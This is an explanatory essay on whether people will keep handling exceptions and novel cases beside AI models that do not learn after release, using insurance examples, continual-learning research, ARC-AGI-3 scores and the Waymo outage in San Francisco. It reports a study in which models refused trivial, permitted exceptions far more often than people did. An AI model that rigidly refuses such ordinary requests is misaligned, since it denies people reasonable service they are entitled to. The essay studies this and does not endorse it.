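# Exceptions and new situations as a lasting human role beside AI that does not learn on the job

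## The argument that people will keep the hard cases

When an organization automates decisions with artificial intelligence (AI), it often leaves some of them to people. At a car insurer, for example, a model checks photographs of a cracked windscreen against the policy and pays the claim within minutes, and it handles most dents and scrapes the same way. Then someone files a claim for a car that sank into the road when a water main burst. The policy excludes floods, but nobody who wrote it had this situation in mind. The software passes the claim to an adjuster, who calls the water company, rereads the exclusion and decides whether to pay.

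Some people see that adjuster as an answer to a much larger worry, that people will gradually lose power to AI as firms and governments need them less. They argue that today's models do not learn on the job, so the models will keep failing in circumstances their developers did not foresee. In their view, organizations will therefore have to keep people who can step in, and those people will keep a real say in what happens. This argument depends on several separate claims about machines, people and firms.

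### Models that stop learning at release

A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large network of numerical weights. The model learns during training, when the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network produces useful output. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, the weights stay fixed after release. Telling the model that it did a good job does not change them. A *static model* is an AI model whose weights do not change between releases, whatever it encounters in use.

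Such a model can still adapt a good deal within a session, because it can use everything in its context window, the text it can process at once. Several models now have room for one to two million tokens (fragments of words), and two million is about 25 novels. If the adjuster pastes in the terms of a new policy, the answers will follow them. The system can also store notes from earlier sessions in a separate database and look them up later. It can also fetch outside documents, as a chatbot does when it searches the web, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

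Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, describes how models lose what they pick up during a session in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025). When he writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites one to show what he wanted, its next suggestion can be good. The model loses this improvement when the session ends. Summaries preserve only part of what was learned. The coding tool Claude Code condenses long sessions into a text, and Patel found that it would often undo an improvement that had taken real effort because the summary left out the reason for it. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions, which would not produce a saxophonist however polished the instructions were.

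The model lacks *continual learning*, which is lasting improvement from experience after release, without a separate retraining by the developer. The adjuster learns this way without noticing. After the burst main, she knows whom to call at the water company and which of its excuses to ignore, and she still knows in the spring. The technical obstacle for models is called catastrophic forgetting. Training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Transformer lists some partial remedies, such as mixing old data in with the new or adding a small set of trainable weights on top of the fixed ones, but these still require someone to retrain the system. Researchers are working on more thorough remedies.

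Fixed weights also have advantages. If a model updated itself on every piece of feedback, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones would probably make it forget much of its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that the results of safety tests done before release might no longer hold for a model that keeps learning. So a developer who could build such a model might still sell some customers a static one.

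### Exceptions and novel situations

An *exception* is a case that the normal procedure does not cover or would handle badly. A *novel situation* is one unlike those on which developers trained or tested the system. The sunken car may well be both, but a case can be one without being the other.

Exceptions and new situations only partly overlap. If a policyholder dies before the insurer has paid for his wrecked car, the case is an exception because the normal procedure would send the money to him. But a large insurer sees such cases all the time, and its model may have had thousands of them in its training data. If a manufacturer brings out a car that appears nowhere in that data, and the first one arrives with a cracked windscreen, the situation is new, but the insurer can still follow the normal procedure of paying for the glass and subtracting the customer's share. Some new situations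 are also exceptions. For example, a procedure that depends on which driver was at fault cannot settle the first collision between two driverless cars.

An AI model's inability to learn on the job mainly limits how it handles new situations. Developers can include a familiar exception in the next round of training, or an insurer can write a rule for it. If most of an insurance adjuster's unusual files are familiar exceptions, the model's inability to learn on the job is a weak reason to expect that she will keep handling them.

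### The worry that the argument answers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the worry. Most accounts of an AI catastrophe involve a sudden event, such as misuse of the technology or a takeover by machines. The paper describes one that could happen without a coordinated grab for power or a jump in what the machines can do. Its argument starts from the question of why economies, states and cultures serve people even as well as they do.

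Economies and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on these systems' dependence on human work and thought, which is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so firms mostly employ people to produce what people want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials can question an order or apply a harsh rule gently. States that can live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to answer less to their citizens.

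AI that does the work better or more cheaply would remove that need. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that hand decisions to AI. Firms and workers would stop investing in skills they expect software to take over, even before it could do so, which the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment". The losses would then spread from one system to another. Companies could spend large AI profits on shaping policy, and a government funded by taxes on those profits would have less reason to care what its voters thought. People might grow richer throughout and still lose influence relative to the machines. In the worse case, they could no longer meet their basic needs.

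In this account, the adjuster's job gives her influence as well as a wage. She can refuse to apply an exclusion she finds indefensible, and her employer must take that into account as long as it needs her.

However, people lose their influence in these scenarios only if machines become good enough to replace their participation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption they share, stated or unstated. The argument about hard cases challenges that assumption. If progress does not give machines the ability to learn from new circumstances, institutions will still need people to do that learning, and the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe will stop before it is complete.

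### Five premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Static models fail on new cases. When circumstances depart from those of its training, the model decides badly, and it goes on doing so until somebody retrains it.
2. Those cases reach a person in time. There is a hand-off, a transfer of the case from the automated system to a person, while there is still something left to decide.
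3. The person can still do the work, although the software now does most of it. (The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reasons for doubt in 1983, in "Ironies of Automation".)
4. Organizations will pay to keep such people, including through the long stretches when the software needs no help.
5. Whoever decides the exceptions holds real authority, meaning effective control over what happens, which can differ from the formal right to decide.

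The conclusion is that people will keep a lasting share of power beside AI, for as long as the models stay static.

The first premise gets nearly all of the attention in public debate, but it proves less than its supporters think. If a model fails on new cases, somebody needs to handle them, but that need doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to. If the first premise is true and the fourth is false, people can lose the hard cases even though the model still can't handle them. The insurer saves the adjuster's salary, the model rejects the claim for the sunken car under the flood exclusion, and another model rejects the owner's complaint. The insurer now has *brittle automation*, which works on ordinary cases and fails badly on unusual ones, with nobody able to correct it.

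The premises also depend on one another. An organization that will not pay for people between emergencies will not have skilled people when an emergency comes, so if the fourth premise fails, the third tends to fail too. Whoever sets the threshold for a hand-off also determines which files the adjuster sees, and so limits how much authority she can have under the fifth premise.

### Who holds which parts

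Few writers, if any, assert all five. The argument combines claims from people who disagree about a good deal, and some of them would object to how others use their claims.

Patel is usually cited for the first premise, but he makes a slightly different complaint, that models don't get better at ordinary tasks with practice. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated the models five out of ten at this work. They never improved, whereas his human editors did, by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. So he still hires a person, which gives some support to the fourth premise as well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came closer to the claim about unfamiliar cases when he told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

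Patel and one of his interview guests, the Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken, had already disagreed about how much human work this protects. Bricken told him to expect the automation of white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress stalled completely, because companies could collect data on each task. Patel guessed that in such a stall less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Patel (2025) returned to the subject in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he observed that the laboratories were building skills into models in advance and argued that this approach would be doomed if a humanlike learner were close.

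But Patel's view does not imply that the human role will last, and anyone who cites his diagnosis to argue that it will has to leave out his forecast. In the June essay he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected very fast change after that, because copies of a model could pool what each had learned, so that a single system would in effect be learning every job at once.

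The argument's picture of human work comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a future in which control stays mainly with people and organizations, and a growing share of people's work is "AI control", roughly the supervision and restraint of AI systems. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan predicts that most tasks will eventually consist of AI control and specification, which means saying what the systems should do. He compares the change to the industrial revolution, which redefined work almost completely.

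The two do not rest any of this on the first premise. In a later guide to their position, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they write that they expect slow effects because organizations, laws and habits change slowly, even if capabilities advance fast. They add that a breakthrough should not count against their view, nor a disappointing model in its favour. Narayanan gives the example of radiology, where Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, yet forecasts now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, rather than attributing this growth to any known skill at which radiologists beat the software. If he is right, people can keep work without being better than the machine at the hard part of it. The guide also describes the pair's outlook as a prescription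 as much as a prediction, which matters when citing it for the fourth premise.

*What will remain for people to do* argues that some human work would remain even if AI did every economically useful task more productively than people. People might keep a comparative advantage in certain tasks, as a slow worker can be worth hiring when the fast one has something more valuable to do. Customers might prefer a human product, and some decisions might seem to require a human conscience. None of these reasons depends on AI being unable to learn on the job, so human work could last even if the argument about hard cases fails.

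*The New Division of Labor* (2004) makes an older form of that argument. In it, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave computers the tasks that people could reduce to rules, and left people the problems that had no rules, along with complicated communication. They saw computers as limited to what programmers could write down. One task they left to people was turning left across oncoming traffic. Driverless taxis can now do this, because machine learning works from examples and doesn't need anybody to state the rule. The first premise moves the limit to whatever the examples did not contain.

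A century earlier Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management", had recommended what he called the exception principle. In *Shop Management* (1903) he advised that a manager should see only condensed reports, in which an assistant had marked the unusually good and bad departures from the standard, so that the manager had time for policy and for judging his subordinates. This matches the second premise, except that a human assistant does the sorting. It also resembles the fifth, since the exceptions end up with the person in charge. In Taylor's factory, though, they went to the manager because he was already in charge. For the modern argument to hold, an adjuster who receives the odd files must gain authority by deciding them.

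## How static models cope with new situations

The first premise, that static models fail on new cases, depends on how unfamiliar the cases are, and a car insurer's unusual files vary a good deal in how unfamiliar they are.

Some cases are rare but known, such as the theft of a car whose owner left the key in it, which insurers have argued over for decades. Other cases combine known parts in a new way. If a policyholder rents out her car through an app and the renter's dog chews through the seat belts, the insurer has rules for rentals and rules for animals, but nobody has applied them together. Conditions can also change gradually. As manufacturers put more sensors into bumpers, the same dent costs a little more to repair each year, even though it looks the same in photographs. Occasionally an event has no precedent, such as the first collision between two driverless cars.

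A static model can cope with each of these in some way. It can draw on its training data about stolen cars and reason from the two known rules to a decision about the dog. It can look up this year's repair prices if somebody keeps a list. For the driverless cars, it can only argue from analogies or explore by trial and error where the situation allows.

### Rare cases and rigid rules

Models did badly in the most direct experiment on rare but known cases, where one would expect them to do best because the relevant knowledge is already in the weights. For *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) wrote ten short scenarios, each with a simple rule and a request that breaks it, and varied the size of the breach over six levels. In one scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and asks you not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs from $10.01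 to $25, depending on the level. In another, a company takes back shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return one that was already torn when it arrived.

In December 2024 the researchers put these questions to 303 Americans recruited online. Each person answered every scenario once, at a random level. When the flour was a cent over the limit, 92.3% bought it. For the torn shirt, 72.7% accepted the return, mostly because the customer was not to blame. When a family's income was one dollar too high for immediate food stamps, 79.1% approved them anyway. The size of the breach also affected decisions, as 40.4% refused to deliver a pizza 0.01 miles beyond the delivery area and 90.6% refused at 15 miles.

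Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta answered the same questions, and they mostly refused regardless of the size of the breach. OpenAI's o1 turned down the torn shirt because it was not in its original condition. Of the 60 combinations of ten scenarios and six levels, people refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60, than Claude in 58, than Llama in 55, and than Gemini, the most flexible of the four families, in 48.

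The researchers then tried two remedies that did not change the models' weights. They told the models to apply an ethical theory, which mainly changed the reasons for refusing. GPT-4o, when told to weigh consequences, still declined to buy the flour, on the grounds that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. They also had models reason step by step. For GPT-4o mini, this cut the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6. Neither remedy added an instruction to ignore differences of a few cents, which is what a manager would try first with a literal-minded new clerk. A firm might therefore get further with prompts than the experiment suggests.

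Fine-tuning, which is further training that does change the weights, worked much better. GPT-4o started 42.6 points away from people's refusal rates. Training on bare yes-or-no answers cut the gap to 29.3 points, and training on just 50 answers with the person's explanation attached cut it to 15.9. Adding explanations did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap fell from 37.4 points to 21.9 with them and to 16.2 without them.

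The improvement also carried over to new scenarios. When the researchers trained a model on explanations from one scenario and tested it on the other nine, the average gap was 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini. A model that had only learned to say yes more often might produce a similar figure, so they compared the models' refusals with people's, first with the levels of severity in their true order and then with the levels shuffled. The match was far better in the true order, so the models had learned some of people's sense of proportion.

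These results have limits. The study compares the models with laypeople, and a professional loan officer might stick closer to the rule, sometimes for good legal reasons. The researchers also queried the more expensive models only a few times, ten per combination for Claude Opus 4 and five for Claude Sonnet 4. All thirteen models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the refusal rates do not describe the systems that firms were buying in late 2026. Practitioners had also noticed the rigidity. DiSorbo and colleagues quote Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who complained in October 2025 that reinforcement learning had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions" when writing code.

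The more serious problem for the argument about hard cases is that a torn shirt is a familiar exception. The models refused because of how their developers had trained them to treat rules, and a few dozen examples removed much of that tendency. If anything, the experiment shows that a developer could easily make the next release handle this kind of exception.

### When conditions drift

A gradual shift poses a different problem, because each case still looks ordinary. In *Keeping AI on Track After Deployment*, Lawinski reports a warning from Sean Kennedy, security chief at the insurance services company Patra. Kennedy said an AI workflow can begin to produce unexpected results when its data, forms or connected systems change, even though the model has stayed the same. For instance, a repair shop might start listing sensor recalibration on a separate line, and the model might leave it out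 of the total.

A static model can often keep up with new facts by looking them up, and retraining does not always do better. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that researchers at Georgia Tech tested retraining on invented elections, typhoons and football results for 2030 to 2035, which no model could have seen before. They had a second language model turn these events into news articles and practice questions, then trained existing models on the material. The method, called Synapse, raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 to 79%, against 54% for a rival method, and helped most with questions that required connecting several events. But the updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as the wind speed of an imaginary hurricane, and an ordinary database search worked better for those.

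An insurer that mainly needs current repair prices can leave the model's weights unchanged and maintain a good database. Retraining helps more when the model must account for how several changes affect one another, such as a shortage of sensors that lengthens repairs and so raises the bill for hire cars. In both cases, somebody has to notice that conditions have changed. A price list helps only if a person or another system updates it, and the model is unlikely to look for a new line on a form unless it is told the line exists.

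### Working out unfamiliar rules

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of whether machines can work out rules that nobody has explained to them. The foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, hired game developers to make a set of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal. It can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and it has to infer from what happens how the game works and what counts as winning.

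The developers tried to make each game new by leaving out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and by avoiding resemblance to existing video games. They also compared the games with each other. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones, so the test covers new combinations of known parts as well as unfamiliar rules. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number needed by people seeing the game for the first time, so blind trial and error lowers it.

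At the release in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. The foundation's explanation was that models that reason step by step can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and each answer can be checked exactly. Programming meets both conditions. Most insurance disputes do not meet the second, since no program can certify that an adjuster read a flood exclusion correctly.

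But some of the failure on the games came from the harness, the software that passes the model each screen and carries out its moves. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead of cutting it off, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

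OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, and the fix it recommends is its own software. Still, the weights were the same in both runs, so the whole improvement came from better memory. When a static model seems unable to learn from experience, the cause may be partly its memory system, which a customer can replace without retraining the model.

In September 2026 a new release, GPT-6 Astra, did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. With those features, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The fair comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, both on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including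 TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans in its own shorthand. In a separate trial, where it could also run code, it played a maze game with guards. It wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a further program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Its weights did not change during any of this. With a decent memory, at least one static model has learned unfamiliar rules about as efficiently as people do, so static models do not always fail on new cases.

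It is less clear how much of this ability carries over to a workplace. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Players also see the consequences of a move at once, and a bad move does little harm. An adjuster cannot reject the claim for the sunken car, see whether the owner sues, and then start over. She may not learn for years that she misread the exclusion, if she learns at all. A player also knows from the first screen that the rules are unfamiliar. A model that has settled thousands of ordinary flood claims gets no such signal when the water comes from a burst main, so any mistake may go unnoticed.

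In some ways, though, the workplace is easier than the games. An insurer has plenty of language, documents and precedents to draw on, all of which are missing from the games. Even a collision between two driverless cars resembles other accidents caused by a faulty product. A static model is therefore most likely to fail when past records are misleading and nobody finds out quickly whether the decision was right.

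The games may also not have been entirely new to Astra. The foundation believes that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour code for those puzzles although the prompt never mentioned it. Similar training may have helped Astra, in which case part of its score reflects preparation. Even then, people who hope to keep the hard cases could lose them, because preparation also lets models take cases over. The foundation's first test, from 2019, remained difficult for about five years, whereas scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months.

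### Attempts to make models keep learning

A model can use notes to get through a game of a few hundred moves. Notes are less likely to be enough for years in the same job, because Patel found that summaries lose a lot. Several laboratories are working on real continual learning instead.

The optimists include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in August 2025 that the problem might be less difficult than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Transformer describes two designs that Google has tried. Titans attaches to a large frozen network a small memory network that adjusts its weights whenever something surprising happens. Nested Learning gives a model fast layers, which change immediately, and slow ones, which preserve older knowledge. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally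 curable" in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The episode is about the company the two men founded to build agents that learn from their own experience.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was no breakthrough and probably just made the model forget a little less. People still have to feed such a model prepared data. Liu thinks a system that learned as well as a human would have to gather its own data from whatever it encountered and work out for itself what problem it was solving. Google's tests had not shown that the model could learn new skills in real settings, and it was tiny by commercial standards, with at most 1.3 billion weights. Even the lead author of the Nested Learning paper, Ali Behrouz, doubted it was enough.

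Others think the effort may be unnecessary. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects larger systems with more context to become indistinguishable from a human learner without any special method. The ARC-AGI-3 results give this view some support, at least for tasks that fit into a single session.

By September 2026, people who train models for a living still considered learning on the job an unsolved problem. Patel (2026) interviewed three of them in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, and the journalist 张 summarized the conversation in Chinese in *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"). One of the three, Charlie O'Neill, said that the coding company Cursor tests its model every five hours and deploys the new version if it has improved. But he said that repeatedly making small updates for one customer or task with the usual methods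 leads to catastrophic forgetting after a few hundred updates. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the weights so little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

Another guest, Beren Millidge, saw a basic tension between being able to change and staying stable. A model that a company keeps training eventually stops improving, and then the company has to build a new one. All three still expected the interval between releases to shrink from about three months to a week, then a day, then an hour, at which point they would consider the problem solved.

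With hourly releases, a decision an adjuster makes on Monday morning can be part of the software by lunchtime. The adjuster would hardly notice the difference between this and continual learning in the strict sense.

More radical methods remain at an early stage. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities described a model that edited its own weights without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model's best result was a rise from 57.2% to 63.8% on a set of mathematics problems. Each attempt started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

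### How each release shrinks the human share

Between releases, people decide the cases that a static model cannot handle, and a firm that records those decisions is building a training set. The adjuster's note on why she paid for the sunken car could teach the next version to pay similar claims. Some companies, including Trajectory, an American start-up with 18 employees, sell this as a service. Trajectory's customers connect its platform to the software they use at work. According to Inc. Russia, the platform collects data on the model's performance and retrains it automatically, and customers already use it to teach models the finer points of contract analysis and company valuation. The founders say that people keep control of the training.

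A simple model of the process helps to show where it leads. Let e(t) be the share of all cases that need a person after release number t. Each release absorbs a fraction a of those cases, and new kinds of trouble add n percentage points before the next one. Then

e(t+1) = (1 − a) e(t) + n

Suppose that 6% of an insurer's claims need a person, that each new model release can handle 60% of those, and that new circumstances add half a percentage point each time. (These numbers are invented.) The first release leaves 2.4%, and new cases bring the total to 2.9%. The same calculation gives 1.66% after the second release and about 1.16% after the third.

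The decline slows because each release has less left to absorb. It stops when each release absorbs as much as new circumstances add, so that a × e = n. The share therefore settles at n/a, here 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83%. The starting share affects only how long this takes. An insurer that began with people handling 20% of its claims would also end at 0.83%, but later.

| | Absorbed per release (a) | New cases per release (n) | Share after one release | After three | Long-run share |
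|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60% | 0.5 points | 2.9% | 1.16% | 0.83% |
| Slower absorption | 30% | 0.5 points | 4.7% | 3.15% | 1.67% |
| Faster change in the world | 60% | 1 point | 3.4% | 1.94% | 1.67% |

The human share stays above zero as long as n does, and there is a reasonable argument that n always will. Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed hold that the world is vastly more complex than any system that tries to represent it, so every approximation needs constant updating. People who believe there will always be hard cases for humans are probably right. But under quite ordinary assumptions, the same formula puts the human share below one case in a hundred, and it is still only about one in sixty if absorption is half as fast or new cases appear twice as quickly.

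More frequent releases lower the floor further. If the half point of new cases arrives over a quarter, each monthly release has to deal with only about 0.17 points. If each release still absorbed 60%, the long-run share would fall to 0.28%. It would probably absorb less, since it would have only one month's files to learn from, and O'Neill's experience with many small updates suggests that something else might get worse. How much a release absorbs also depends on what people write down. GPT-4o learned more from 50 explained decisions than from 303 unexplained ones, and a case that nobody recognizes as a mistake never enters the training set.

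The formula also understates the human role, because it applies the same rate of absorption to every case, whereas real releases absorb the easy ones first. Suppose that a tenth of the new cases can never be absorbed, perhaps because the law requires a person to decide them, and that such cases keep coming. Each release would then leave another 0.05 points of cases permanently with people. The human share would still fall at first, but later it would rise by one point every twenty releases. In the long run, the size of this remainder matters more than how well today's models cope with new situations.

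In the basic example, an insurer with 100,000 claims a year starts with 6,000 that need a person. If an adjuster can settle 500 of these a year, the insurer needs twelve adjusters. At the long-run share, 833 claims need a person, which is work for fewer than two adjusters, and the insurer would need about seven times as many claims to keep all twelve busy. If it keeps all twelve without that growth, each will handle about 70 hard cases a year instead of 500 and get much less practice.

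## Whether an unfamiliar case reaches a person in time

The calculation of the shrinking human share assumed that every case needing a person reaches one. This can happen if the software refers the claim for the sunken car to an adjuster, or if someone supervising the software notices that it is about to reject a claim it should pay. The second premise holds only if at least one of these happens in time.

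### When a system should refer a case

The usual rule is to refer a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a person's time. Suppose a model is 98% confident that it should reject a $4,000 claim, and that a wrong rejection would cost the insurer about $4,000 in legal fees and lost business. The expected cost of an error is 2% of that, or $80. If half an hour of an adjuster's time costs $40, she should look at the file. At 99.5% confidence the expected cost is only $20, and the model should decide alone. (This assumes that she gets it right. If she makes mistakes too, what matters is how many fewer she makes than the model.)

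In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this kind of division in an online experiment where people judged whether statements were true. They first measured how accurate people were at each level of the model's confidence. When the model was confident, people who could see its estimate still did worse than the model alone, so the best policy was to automate those cases and give people the uncertain ones. A second round confirmed this, and the mixed policy clearly beat full automation. Showing people the model's estimate on the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

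This supports the second premise by giving a well-run organization a reason to send doubtful cases to people. But the rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 98% of the decisions it makes with 98% confidence are right. Agarwal and colleagues consider this a fairly weak requirement. A designer can correct the confidence scores by comparing past scores with past outcomes, and can repeat the correction if conditions change slowly. But the designer can't do this for an unprecedented event, because there are no past outcomes to compare.

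Confidence scores are therefore least dependable on unfamiliar inputs. The claim for the sunken car looks so much like ordinary flood claims that the model could reject it with a confidence score of 99%, and the adjuster would never see it. A stricter threshold would send the adjuster many more ordinary claims and might still miss this one. The insurer could add a separate test of how unusual each file looks, but a file can look unusual for reasons that don't matter, such as a handwritten form.

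### When unfamiliar cases arrive together

In an invented example, an insurer receives 100,000 claims in a year, of which 1% are unfamiliar. Its system flags 80% of the unfamiliar claims and 5% of the ordinary ones for adjusters to review. The adjusters receive 800 unfamiliar claims and 4,950 ordinary ones, so about 14% of the 5,750 referrals are unfamiliar. They never see the other 200 unfamiliar claims.

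Then a faulty software update makes a popular car brake without warning, and the share of unfamiliar claims rises to 20%. At the same flagging rates, the adjusters now receive 16,000 unfamiliar claims and 4,000 ordinary ones, and they don't see the other 4,000 unfamiliar claims.

| | Normal year | Shock, 80% flagged | Shock, none flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar claims | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
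| Referrals to people | 5,750 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Unfamiliar share of referrals | 14% | 80% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar claims that pass unseen | 200 | 4,000 | 20,000 |

The twelve adjusters in the earlier example could each settle 500 referrals a year, just enough for a normal year. Handling the shock would take forty adjusters, even if an unfamiliar claim takes no longer than an ordinary one. If an unfamiliar claim takes six times as long, the total work grows about tenfold.

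Claims about chewed seat belts and forgotten keys have separate causes, so they arrive at a fairly steady rate and an insurer can staff for them. Claims from a new situation often share a cause, which brings thousands of them in the same week. An insurer that sets its staffing by the average year will have too few people in the year it most needs them, but keeping spare adjusters costs money.

The last column of the table shows what might happen if the system does not recognize the new kind of claim at all. A system with an overall detection rate of 80% can flag nearly every case of one kind and almost none of another. A shock consists mostly of one kind of case. If the system misses that kind, adjusters receive fewer referrals than in a normal year, while the software wrongly decides 20,000 claims.

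### Waymo's remote assistants

When one of Waymo's robotaxis meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a question to a remote assistance agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

In a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo says that its agents wait for requests from the cars rather than watching or driving them. The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An answer takes seconds on average. The car keeps making its own driving decisions in the meantime, and it usually resolves the question before anybody replies. It can also reject the advice. A more experienced team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police.

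One agent can serve 43 cars only because few of them need help at once, but nobody outside the companies knows how few. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how often remote workers step in, and all seven refused to say, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a confirmation request to a human agent. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) claims that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that the outage caused a spike in these requests, and that the resulting backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director later told the city's supervisors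 that the cars had coped well at first, but that by evening the requests were overloading the staff.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts more than 1,500 robotaxis that stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, based on Waymo's data, though one car may account for several stops. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in firefighters' way at two fires, including the one at the substation. The mayor told reporters that he had called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, according to *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025).

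Some rough arithmetic shows how quickly such a desk can fall behind. If 1,500 cars asked for help at the same moment and 70 agents took half a minute over each, the last car would wait more than ten minutes. It would then drive to the next dark junction and perhaps ask again. (Waymo has not published the number of agents on duty that night.)

As the second premise requires, the cars' software recognized an unusual situation and asked for help, although it already had a workable rule for dead traffic lights. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, called the breakdown an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars, Fortune (2025) reported. He also wanted regulators to demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*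 (2025). More agents might not have been enough, because some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if agents treat each request as a separate problem.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request human confirmation. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small, and it now sends the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out on their own. At a hearing in March 2026, the company would not tell the supervisors when it would increase its capacity to respond, according to SFCTA. The change may well be good for passengers and ambulances. But the company responded to a shortage of people during an emergency by removing a human decision, whereas the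 argument about hard cases implies that it would add staff.

Motional, another developer, describes a similar trend in its letter to Markey's office. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because the cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Motional also adds the plans its agents have reviewed to its training data.

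Even when a case reaches a person in time, the hand-off can fail. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. Waymo's safeguard against bad advice did not prevent the mistake, perhaps because the question was about the very thing the car could not judge.

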